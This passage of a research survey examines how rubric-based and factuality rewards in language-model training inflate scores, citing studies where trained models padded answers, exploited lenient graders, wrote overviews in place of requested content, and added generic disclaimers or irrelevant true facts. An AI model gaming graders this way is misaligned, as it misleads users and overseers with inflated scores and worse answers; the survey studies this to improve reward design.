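The first three criteria in the table are *presence-based*, meaning an answer meets them by including something, while the fourth is *absence-based* and is met by avoiding something. If every criterion is presence-based and all the weights are equal, the reward is recall over a reference list, with the same break-even probability of zero.

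Absence-based criteria can raise the break-even probability. If a further passage has probability p of meeting a presence-based criterion of weight w, and probability q of breaking an absence-based one of weight v, adding it raises the expected score only when pw > qv. But with yes-or-no grading, an answer can break each criterion only once. The longer answer in the table has already lost its five points for accuracy, so ten more doubtful statements about ankles would not lower its score further, whereas an F-score would count each of them.

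Longer answers can earn more points even without training. Two models scored higher on the clinical rubrics of *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) when the prompt asked for more detail.

### Grader error and rubric design

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. They took the rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection written by machines. For each subject they ran the training twice, changing only the grader. They used GPT-4o-mini as the weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B, which is considerably more expensive to run, as the strong one.

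A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the training but took no part in it. Before training, the strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak grader agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

Rising reward can mislead for two reasons. The grader may credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or it may apply every criterion correctly while the rubric leaves out something that matters. The panel regraded the same answers with the same rubrics to measure grader error. It then compared answers from the trained and original models, without seeing any rubric, to look for flaws in the rubrics.

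To measure grader error, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated how often all three panel members rejected the credit a model had just begun to receive for a criterion. Under the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise when trained on the medical prompts with the weak grader.

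The graders erred by accepting answers that met only half of a two-part requirement, crediting points the answer only implied, or accepting a passage on the right topic that didn't make the required point. A long answer that touches on many topics gives a lenient grader more chances to make such errors, and the growth in answer length fits this explanation. Medical answers became 4.1 times as long under the weak grader and 2.8 times as long under the strong one, while science answers became 2.4 and 1.6 times as long. The weak grader's medical answers may have stopped growing only because training capped them at 2,000 tokens, roughly the length they reached.

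### A higher score for a worse answer

The comparison without rubrics focuses on the medical run with the strong grader, where grader error was smallest. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without them. Both comparisons had a majority winner on 432 of the 500 prompts, and on 304 of those (70%) the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it.

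The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The last column gives the same comparison on HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics.

| Quality | Original | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
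| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The judges' instructions favored shorter answers. Judges were to rate conciseness as one of the five qualities and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it accounts for some of the preference for the original model. The factual correctness scale also depends on the number of errors: an answer with no errors gets a 7, one with one or two gets a 5, and one with five or more gets a 1. A model that wrote three times as much at the same error rate would therefore get a lower rating.

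An analysis of individual claims suggests that something like this happened. Mahmoud and colleagues extracted the factual claims from answers to 200 prompts at eight points in training. They compared answers only within each prompt, because hard prompts have both lower rubric scores and more errors, so pooling all the prompts hides the effect of training. Answers that met more presence-based criteria contained more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect was unrelated to the criteria met (−0.01). A precision score would therefore have missed the extra errors. Meeting more absence-based criteria was unrelated to the number of claims and was associated with a slightly lower error rate (−0.12).

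Average answer length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over the run. Length correlated with the share of presence-based criteria met (0.53) but not with the share of absence-based criteria met.

### What the rubrics asked for

To see what the rubrics rewarded, Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from the 500 prompts, about 26 per prompt, into categories. They then measured how well the original and trained models met the criteria in each category.

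| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met by original | Met by trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| List several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| State a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Give a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Follow a style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| All presence-based | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Contain no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
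| Avoid something specific | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| All absence-based | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The remaining 1.1% of the weight fitted neither group. Safety disclaimers improved most, and they are about the easiest thing to add, since one stock sentence about seeing a doctor suits almost any medical question. The 90.2% somewhat overstates how much of the weight extra text can help to meet, because it includes style criteria, such as using clear, jargon-free language, that writing more doesn't help with. Without them the share is still 79%.

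Almost all of the 13.5-point rise in the total score came from presence-based criteria. Lower scores on absence-based criteria reduced the total by less than 0.2 points. Changing the weights would not have reversed the result, because even if the two kinds of criteria had counted equally, the same changes would have raised the total by about 6 points. The judges saw a large decline, but scores on the absence-based criteria barely reflected it.

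One reason is that wanted content is much easier to list than possible faults. Someone writing a rubric about blood changes in pregnancy can take a good answer and note its main points, such as plasma increasing more than red cells. A bad answer might misstate a dose, cite a trial that never took place, give advice meant for a different patient, or hide an urgent warning in the eighth paragraph. The writer would have to guess which faults the model's answers will have, and training can change them. A general criterion such as "contains no incorrect statements" covers many faults at once, but it is harder to grade because the grader has to check every sentence instead of just finding a particular fact.

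On HealthBench, presence-based criteria carry 76.1% of the weight and absence-based criteria carry 22.5%. The trained model's answers became 1.7 times as long on this benchmark, and its overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to the more balanced rubrics. That balance could explain a smaller rise in the rubric score, but not the smaller changes in length and ratings, because the model did not train on HealthBench's rubrics and the judges who gave these ratings did not see them. The difference more likely comes from the prompts.

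Using the strong grader more than halved the loss in quality. According to the judges who saw no rubric, training with the weak grader lowered overall quality by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, while training with the strong grader lowered it by 0.95 and 0.31. But even in science, the model trained with the strong grader won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained each setting once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs. All the judges were models. Those on the panel agreed fairly well with medical and science experts on whether an answer meets a criterion, but the main finding rests on their preferences without a rubric, which that test didn't cover. The link between the rubrics' make-up and answer length is a correlation. To test whether it is causal, Mahmoud and colleagues would need to train again with different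 rubrics, such as ones with more criteria against specific faults, which they name as a next step.

### Changing how the criteria add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports experiments of this kind, with three training runs per setting. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical prompts from RubricHub and scored it in two ways on HealthBench. *Coverage* was the score on the criteria written for each prompt. *Appropriateness* was the score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

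Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which was that the referral not be buried in verbose text. As in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, some of the gain in coverage depended on the grader. On the same answers, coverage rose by 17.7 points when scored by a judge from the training grader's model family, but by 5.5 when scored by the outside judge.

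The paper attributes the problem to the weighted sum, which lets an answer that misses the one decision that matters make up the points with several easy additions. To test this before any training, the researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a concrete item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and adding substantial material that no criterion asked for raised it by 22.7. Recommending an unjustified, risky test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9. Paraphrasing alone changed the reward by about one point, so neither of these errors was meaningfully penalized.

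They then trained new models with different rewards. Some rewards kept the weighted sum but changed something else, and others combined the same criteria differently.

| Reward | Length in characters | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3,000 | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 11,700 | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, response limit halved | 6,800 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, more weight on critical criteria | 12,400 | 32.0 | 25.3 |
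| Weighted sum, plus a criterion for staying in scope | 10,600 | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Criteria in groups that must hold together | 10,400 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 10,700 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 9,800 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric, plus a penalty for drifting | 4,900 | 30.5 | 48.0 |

ProRubric, the paper's proposed method, rewrites the criteria as two to five groups. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets everything in the group and avoids a stated fault, such as delaying urgent care. The last row adds a mild penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour.

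Grouping the criteria raised appropriateness by 9 points without changing their wording, and length barely changed, so the way criteria are combined matters. The paper goes further and calls length "the vehicle, not the cause", because answers that were 42% shorter scored hardly any better. That evidence is weaker than it looks, since the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the original model's. Among the models trained by reinforcement learning in the medical experiments, only those that wrote under 5,000 characters came within seven points of the original's appropriateness. But all of those were trained with a penalty for drifting from the original model, which limits every change and not only length, so their results don't show whether length was the cause either.

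The results are also compatible with Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the rubrics omit important faults. Adding one criterion, which asked the model to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, raised appropriateness by 8 points, almost as much as grouping did. The paper doesn't count this criterion as part of its method because it closely resembles what the physician criteria check. That resemblance isn't a drawback for a developer who wants shorter and more relevant answers. The two remedies also work together, and ProRubric with the extra criterion reached 43.1.

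On a common set of four criteria, scores fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. On writing tasks, two judges who saw no rubric also preferred the trained model's answers almost every time. In science, one judge preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 comparisons, while the other chose the original in 90% of the comparisons where it had a clear preference. The first judge evidently gave more weight to the extra completeness than to the extra length.

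### Checklists and a criterion against padding

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had already added a criterion of this kind in an earlier project, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They turned 130,000 user instructions into checklists of yes-or-no questions, each weighted from 0 to 100. To write a checklist, a model read several answers of varying quality and listed the ways they could fail. A requirement was anything whose absence would make an answer fail. This definition naturally leads to criteria that check whether something is present.

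A 72-billion-parameter grader scored each answer from 0 to 100 on every item, and a program took the weighted average. The smaller model then learned from pairs of answers, with the higher-scoring one as the example to follow.

In early experiments, the trained model sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. For example, a model asked for a business plan might describe what each section would cover. An overview can mention many checklist items in little space, so the model exploited the reward for coverage without necessarily writing more.

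Viswanathan and colleagues responded by adding the same requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. Under it, an answer must address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and in a tone that suits the context. They don't report a comparison with and without this requirement, so its effect is unknown. The final model improved on all five of their benchmarks, and length alone doesn't explain the gains. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to everyday requests, correcting for length reduced the gain from 2.7 points to 0.9. On Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder prompts, correcting for style increased the gain from 3.3 points to 5.6.

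### Research reports and rubrics that change

Rubrics suit long research reports because readers expect such reports to cover a lot. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and scientific papers and write reports with citations. Their reward is the weighted sum, except that the grader can also give half credit for a partly met criterion.

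They were concerned that a model would learn to exploit a fixed rubric, so they update theirs during training. A language model reads several reports on the same question and writes new criteria. Positive criteria reward useful content that the rubric lacked, and negative ones penalize bad habits, including copying retrieved text word for word, which makes citations look accurate. A program then drops any criterion on which all the reports score the same and keeps those that separate the reports best.

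If every report is padded, a criterion against padding gives them all the same score, and the program drops it. Keeping it would make no difference, because the training signal comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. A criterion can discourage a habit only while some of the model's answers are still free of that habit, so developers need to add the criterion early.

Training raised the model's average over four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. All four also use rubrics, so the gain doesn't show whether the reports became more useful or only more complete. Shao and colleagues found that the runs with the highest training reward did not always do best on the benchmarks. In a shorter experiment with fixed rubrics based on web searches, the score on one benchmark of scientific reports rose from 73.4 to 82.8, while the other three stayed level or fell slightly. Models trained with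 rubrics that changed during training scored up to two points higher on average than those trained with fixed ones.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, saw a similar gap when they trained a model to write short fiction. With a fixed rubric, the reward rose almost to its maximum, while the win rate against the original model fluctuated without consistent improvement. They changed the grader to compare pairs of stories instead of scoring each one separately, and they introduced the criteria one at a time, every 100 training steps, with half the weight on the newest. The win rate reached 73.9%, compared with 57.5% under the fixed rubric. Human readers preferred the new model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time, which is stronger evidence of quality than another model's grading.

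Some developers of changing rubrics also limit length directly. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about sound recordings, using a rubric reward and a length penalty, and the model's responses stayed about the same length. Without the penalty, responses grew until training became unstable. When the reward depended only on the final answer, responses shrank almost to nothing.

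### When rubric training makes answers shorter

Rubric rewards don't always produce long answers. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training on prompts with detailed instructions, each with about seven expert-written criteria. Average length on the test prompts fell from 1,097 to 733 tokens, while the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports a similar drop for health questions, from an average of 683 tokens before training to 425 with human-written rubrics and 364 with the paper's own reusable criteria.

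Neither paper tested why its answers became shorter. Starting length probably doesn't explain the shorter answers to health questions, since Mahmoud and colleagues' model started with answers of about 500 tokens and later wrote far longer ones. The number and type of criteria seem more likely to matter. A short answer can meet seven criteria more easily than 26, and detailed instructions often include limits that a longer answer would break.

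A drop in length doesn't rule out other kinds of gaming. *Health-SCORE* warns that a model could still learn repetitive or templated answers that satisfy the grader, and recommends checking with criteria that people wrote independently of the training rubric.

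## Unsupported and irrelevant details

When a score rewards detail, a model that doesn't know enough to fill a longer answer can guess, or it can add true statements that don't answer the question. A precision score counts wrong guesses as errors but gives full credit for true statements that are irrelevant.

Chen and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, what the Bellevue Hospital Center is. It wrote a long profile of the New York hospital, with sections on notable people, statistics and awards. In an example of guessing, it listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist at the hospital. After training for factuality, the model dropped the list of notable people and gave the hospital's address.

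### Guessing when the known facts run out

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer answers are less accurate. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They varied only the requested length, from about 100 words to about 500. A program checked each claim against a Wikipedia page and searched Google for any claim the page didn't support.

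The precision of the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

These averages include the safe facts that even the shortest answer contains. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, the claims in the extra 400 words of the longest biographies, compared with the shortest, are 89.5% accurate. The longest biographies would then contain almost nine times as many false claims as the shortest, in five times as many words. A claim that is 89.5% likely to be right is still well worth adding under F1 if it is also on the reference list, because F1's break-even probability never exceeds 50%.

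The program disagreed with human annotators on 11% of a sample of 786 claims, so its error rate is larger than the drop it measured. Errors that are equally common at every length would not create a trend, but longer answers probably contain more obscure details, which a quick search may fail to confirm even when they are true.

Zhao and colleagues considered three possible reasons for the drop. Early errors might lead to later ones, a long text might be harder for the model to track, or the model might run out of facts it recalls reliably and turn to ones it recalls less reliably.

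To test whether one error leads to more, they first checked whether false claims clustered together. A claim was slightly more likely to be false if the one before it was false (a correlation of about 0.1), but this correlation disappeared for claims two apart. They then falsified the first sentence of each biography, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and had the model continue the text.

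| Opening sentence | Precision of first sentence | Precision of second sentence | Precision of everything after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the model wrote it | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Falsified | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The false opening barely affected the text that followed. A wrong date of birth is a mild test, though, because little else in a biography depends on it, and a wrong profession might have a larger effect.

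One experiment tested the effect of a long text by requesting a section on a person's early or personal life, followed by a 200-word section on their career. The precision of the career section stayed between 92.3% and 92.8% as the first section grew from roughly 100 words to more than 400.

The test for running out of facts had the model write a total of 400 words, either all about one part of a person's life or divided between two. Dividing them raised precision from 86.0% to 88.3% for early life and career, and from 82.5% to 85.4% for early life and personal life. Since the answers were equally long, the lower precision on a single part must come from asking for more about a narrower subject.

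This makes running out of facts the best of the three explanations, although Zhao and colleagues inferred it from GPT-4o's answers and couldn't directly check what the model knew. One of their examples fits it poorly. In a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o dated his time as a chief justice from February 2010, but in a 200-word version it incorrectly wrote that he rose to the post in 2009, even though it had a different date available.

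Other studies give early errors a larger role. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) put several factual questions into one prompt and found that accuracy declined from the first fact requested to the last. Accuracy also rose from 30% to 57% after four correct answers in a row. The increase doesn't show that one correct answer helps with the next, because a run of correct answers may mean that the model is more accurate on that subject.

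*Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) offers stronger evidence because it changed the text, as Zhao and colleagues did. Removing invented objects from the second sentence of an image description made new ones less likely in later sentences. Errors may spread more easily in scene descriptions, because a model that has invented a table may go on to describe what is on it.

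A model can also add facts when its task is only to edit someone else's text. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) had models edit doctors' replies to patients to make them more empathetic, which requires a change of tone rather than new information. Edited replies that were originally under 200 characters contained 1.45 to 1.90 times as many facts as the originals, depending on the model, while those originally over 600 characters gained almost none. The models apparently treated short replies as incomplete.

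The models added facts to short replies, and precision was 12 to 23 points lower for these than for long replies in every model except Gemini-2.5-Flash. Mistral did worst, at 65% for short replies and 88% for long ones. Gemini also added facts to short replies, but its precision stayed between 90% and 95% at every length. A model can therefore expand a short text without inventing much, at least when the additions follow from the original text.

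### True statements that don't answer the question

Chen and colleagues encountered the problem of irrelevant details while training a model to be more factual. In an early experiment, they asked the model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could say more about immigration law. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well on both precision and detail, although only one of its facts was about Wildes. They point out that, in the extreme case, a model could recite the same encyclopedia article in response to every question.

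Their reward therefore has three parts:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

Here F is the number of supported claims in the answer and T is the total number of claims, so the first part is close to precision. The second part rewards detail. Because of the logarithm, going from 10 supported claims to 20 adds more than three times as much reward as going from 50 to 60. The third part is meant to keep answers relevant. The original model writes its own answer and compares the two, and W is 1 if it prefers the new answer and 0 otherwise. λ and μ weight the second and third parts, and any answer in the wrong format gets −1.

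Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different weights and averaged the results over six sets of questions. For the win rate, GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of the original model.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
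| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model trained on precision and detail scored much higher than the original on precision and number of supported claims, but the judge preferred its answers only 36.9% of the time. Chen and colleagues examined the answers and found that general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question had inflated both scores. Rewarding precision and relevance produced a win rate of 54.4% and kept most of the gain in precision. Multiplying the weight on detail by ten lowered the win rate to 45.7%, even with the relevance reward in place.

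The break-even probability helps explain why general statements are attractive. Suppose an answer has 40 claims, 30 of them supported. Under the precision term alone, another claim raises the expected reward only if it is more than 73% likely to be supported. The threshold falls to 72% with λ = 0.01 and to 65% with λ = 0.1. A textbook fact about immigration law easily meets these thresholds, but an uncertain detail of one lawyer's career may not. Rewarding precision therefore favours safe generalities, and the win rate fell even without a reward for detail.

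By the same calculation, a weight of 0.01 hardly changes the threshold, yet the number of supported claims rose from 30.0 to 38.3. Ordinary variation between training runs could account for some of the increase.

Rewarding precision alone also didn't produce the very short answers that Chen and colleagues warn about. The total number of claims fell only from 45.6 to 40.1, possibly because of the "+1" in the formula. They added it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also makes the precision term slightly reward detail. An answer whose only claim is correct scores 0.5, while an answer with ten claims, all correct, scores 0.91, and one with fifty scores 0.98.

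The win rate measures general quality, so it is only indirect evidence about relevance. Nobody counted the irrelevant claims or had human readers check the results. But a judge's bias toward longer answers can't explain the pattern, because the model with the most claims per answer still lost to the original more often than it won.

A win rate can also fail to reflect false claims. Chen and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, with Qwen 2.5 32B, which doesn't. QwQ had lower precision (38.3% against 51.4%) but made more supported claims (27.3 against 21.9). The judge still preferred QwQ's answers 68% of the time.

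Irrelevant detail also appears in milder forms. The expert reference answers in *Legal Research Bench* (2026) average 536 words and go straight to the rule and the sources behind it. Most models write far more, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averages about 2,320 words. They use the extra words to go through every element of a legal test, including undisputed ones, and to recite background that the question doesn't call for.

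Models that write longer answers tend to meet every requirement on more questions (a correlation of about 0.7). The paper attributes this to ability rather than length, since GPT-5.5 came second with answers of only about 990 words. That is a reasonable reading, but one concise model is not enough evidence to rule out that length helped the others.

### Errors per claim and errors per answer

Accuracy per claim can improve while the share of answers that contain an error stays the same. If an answer makes T claims, and each is wrong with probability e independently of the others, then

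share of answers with at least one error = 1 − (1 − e)^T

With 20 claims and an error rate of 5%, 64% of answers contain at least one wrong claim. If a newer model lowers the error rate to 4% but makes 25 claims, the share is still 64%, and the average answer still contains one wrong claim. Real errors tend to cluster in answers to hard questions, so fewer answers contain an error than the formula predicts, but adding claims still makes an error more likely.

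OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. According to OpenAI, this is because GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per answer.

The 23% figure is ambiguous. Taken literally, as an increase in the share of correct claims, it would mean that at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, since a 23% increase from any higher figure would exceed 100%. OpenAI may instead mean that the share of wrong claims fell by 23%. A modest increase in the number of claims per answer would then explain why the share of answers with an error fell by only the reported 3%. For example, if the error rate fell from 5% to 3.85% while answers grew from 20 claims to 25, the share of answers with an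 error would fall from 64.2% to 62.5%, a relative drop of about 2.5%.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar effect in medical answers. Those that met more of the wanted criteria made more claims, so they contained more false ones even though the error rate stayed steady. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial tasks, reports both the share of claims that are hallucinated and the share of answers that contain at least one hallucinated claim. It counts a claim as hallucinated if nothing in the material the agent gathered supports it and outside evidence contradicts it. Its main score is a rubric score minus points for confirmed factual errors. The agent with the highest rubric score lost 7.58 points to these deductions and fell to fourth place.

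Errors per claim is the better guide for someone who looks up one fact in a long report, while errors per answer matters more to someone who sends the whole report to a client and needs every claim to be right. But errors per answer is also a poor target by itself, because a model can improve it by saying less. An evaluator also needs the number of correct claims to tell whether a model has become more accurate or is only writing less.

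OpenAI published all three kinds of figure for two GPT-5 models and two older ones in *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart based on real ChatGPT conversations:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
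| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The model gpt-5-thinking made far fewer errors than o3 and almost as many correct claims, so it didn't gain its accuracy by saying much less. o3 and GPT-4o had nearly the same error rate per claim, but o3 made more claims, and its responses were slightly more likely to include a major error. The formula above can't connect the columns, because the first column counts all errors and the second counts only major ones.

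OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) also measures both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers that contain an error. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reduced factual error rates by roughly 60% compared with GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. A reduction that large would be hard to cancel out by adding detail. For example, an answer with 20 claims and a 5% error rate contains one error on average. A 60% cut would lower the rate to 2%, and an answer would then need 50 claims to average one error.

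It is easy to confuse the number of errors in an answer with the share of its claims that are supported. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) asked a model 50 questions with instructions to be concise, neutral or detailed. Concise answers had better raw scores for faithfulness to the source text, but detailed ones did better after a correction for length. The paper attributes the better raw scores to short answers giving the judge fewer claims to flag. That would lower the number of errors per answer, but faithfulness scores of this kind usually measure the share of claims that the source supports, and making fewer claims doesn't by itself raise the average share. The concise answers may have scored higher because the model kept to its safest claims, as GPT-4o seems to have done in the shortest biographies.

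### Invented objects in image descriptions

People can list what a picture contains, so they can measure both coverage and invented details in image descriptions. In *The Devil is in the EOS*, Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025) trained three models to write longer captions solely by lowering the probability of the marker that ends a caption, with no reward for accuracy or detail.

| Model | Growth in length | Listed objects that the caption mentions | Mentioned objects that are not on the list |
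|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (OPT) | 3.0 times | 48.6% → 60.8% | 2.5% → 6.2% |
| BLIP-2 (T5) | 4.3 times | 43.8% → 60.8% | 2.4% → 7.3% |
| PaliGemma | 2.3 times | 54.9% → 57.9% | 3.8% → 4.3% |

The last two columns together give a rough error rate for the additions. For both BLIP-2 models, about 18% of the added objects were not on the list, compared with about 2.5% of the objects in the original captions. The true share of invented objects is probably lower, because the list comes from short human captions that leave out many real objects.

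The extra detail was still useful. With the longer captions, a search program's success rate at finding the right picture among 1,000 street scenes from its caption rose from between 27% and 30% to between 49% and 59%. This test doesn't depend on the object list, so the longer captions were more than padding, but a reader who relies on every object in them would be misled more often.

A model's F-score can rise even as its captions become less coherent. As an alternative to retraining the models, Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva tried preventing them from ending a caption early. On one test set, this raised the BLIP-2 (OPT) model's F1 for objects, attributes and relations from 38.9 to 46.7, slightly above the 46.3 it reached with retraining. But its coherence rating fell from 3.1 to 2.1 out of 5, compared with 2.9 after retraining. Much of the text produced this way consisted of short captions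 strung together.

Reducing invented details can also reduce coverage. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) describes a method that reduced invented objects but also shortened captions from 61.1 words to 29.6 and lowered the share of real objects mentioned from 78% to 70%.

*Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided captions from six models into quarters and compared each sentence with a detailed human description. Sentences that contradicted the description were most common in the middle, where models add finer details. Sentences that neither matched nor contradicted it made up 10% of the first quarter and 28% of the last. Some of these may be correct details that the human writer left out, but many were filler, such as remarks about a calm and pleasant atmosphere.

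They then trained a model with a reward for coverage, separate terms for the middle and the end of the caption, and a penalty for excessive length. One variant replaced the separate terms with a reward that gave more weight to later details. The share of filler in the last quarter was slightly lower than with the full method (30.7% against 32.9%), but the share of contradicted sentences was higher (29.1% against 23.5%). Rewarding later details in general had therefore replaced some of the filler with errors.

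The full method reduced errors in the middle and at the end of captions, but on one test set the captions still grew from 257 tokens to 412. Facts per 100 tokens fell from 5.46 to 3.43, so there were about 14 facts per caption both before and after training. In direct comparisons on those images, the longer captions still won 133 times and lost 6, excluding ties. The number of facts can't explain that margin, though fewer errors may explain part of it.

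## Separating length from quality in comparisons

Hu and colleagues' longer captions may have won because they were better in some way that counting facts doesn't measure, or because the judge favored longer text. The same doubt arises in any comparison where one model writes more than the other.

A longer answer can score higher because it covers more of what the reader needs. It can also score higher because it has more chances to meet a criterion by luck or to mention something a lenient grader accepts, or because the judge may prefer long text regardless of content. In each case the score rises with length, as it did in the medical training runs of Mahmoud and colleagues. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations with experiments that change length and content independently, and with statistical corrections that estimate scores at equal length.

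### Adding padding and cutting content

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five language models from 2024 and 2025 as judges of paired answers. For 50 questions, a model wrote a short answer, averaging 64 words, and an expanded one, averaging 178, meant to elaborate without adding facts. A judgment based only on content should be a tie for these pairs. Another 25 pairs each matched a full answer of about 485 words with a copy cut at a sentence boundary to roughly 40% of its length. Here the longer answer is more complete, so the judge should choose it.

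The first test's score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, so it ranges from −1 to +1.

| Judge | Preference for longer answer, plain prompt | Preference for longer answer, elaborate prompt | Chose the complete answer over the cut one, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
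| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

A judge that always picked the longer text would pass the second test, so we can learn little from it about Llama and the two Gemini models. The test is more informative for GPT-4o and Claude because, with the plain prompt, neither clearly preferred the expanded answers, yet both chose the complete answer almost every time. A judge can therefore reward completeness without rewarding padding. Soumik also concludes that Claude prefers concise answers, but with 50 pairs the random error is up to about 0.14, so Claude's −0.12 could easily be due to chance.

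In 16 of the expansion test's 50 pairs, the answer that was supposed to be longer came out shorter. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, but they don't test padding as intended. No human readers judged whether the elaboration helped, and they might reasonably prefer an answer with an extra example.

The elaborate prompt told the judge to reason step by step and to rate both answers on five qualities, including completeness. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and Soumik recorded a tie if its verdicts disagreed. On a separate set of 400 comparisons, this prompt raised agreement with human raters by 11.5 points for Claude, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.5 for Llama. But it also increased the preference for longer answers in every judge except Gemini 2.5 Pro, possibly because rating completeness leads a judge to reward quantity. A prompt that improves a judge's overall agreement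 with human raters can therefore also make padding more effective.

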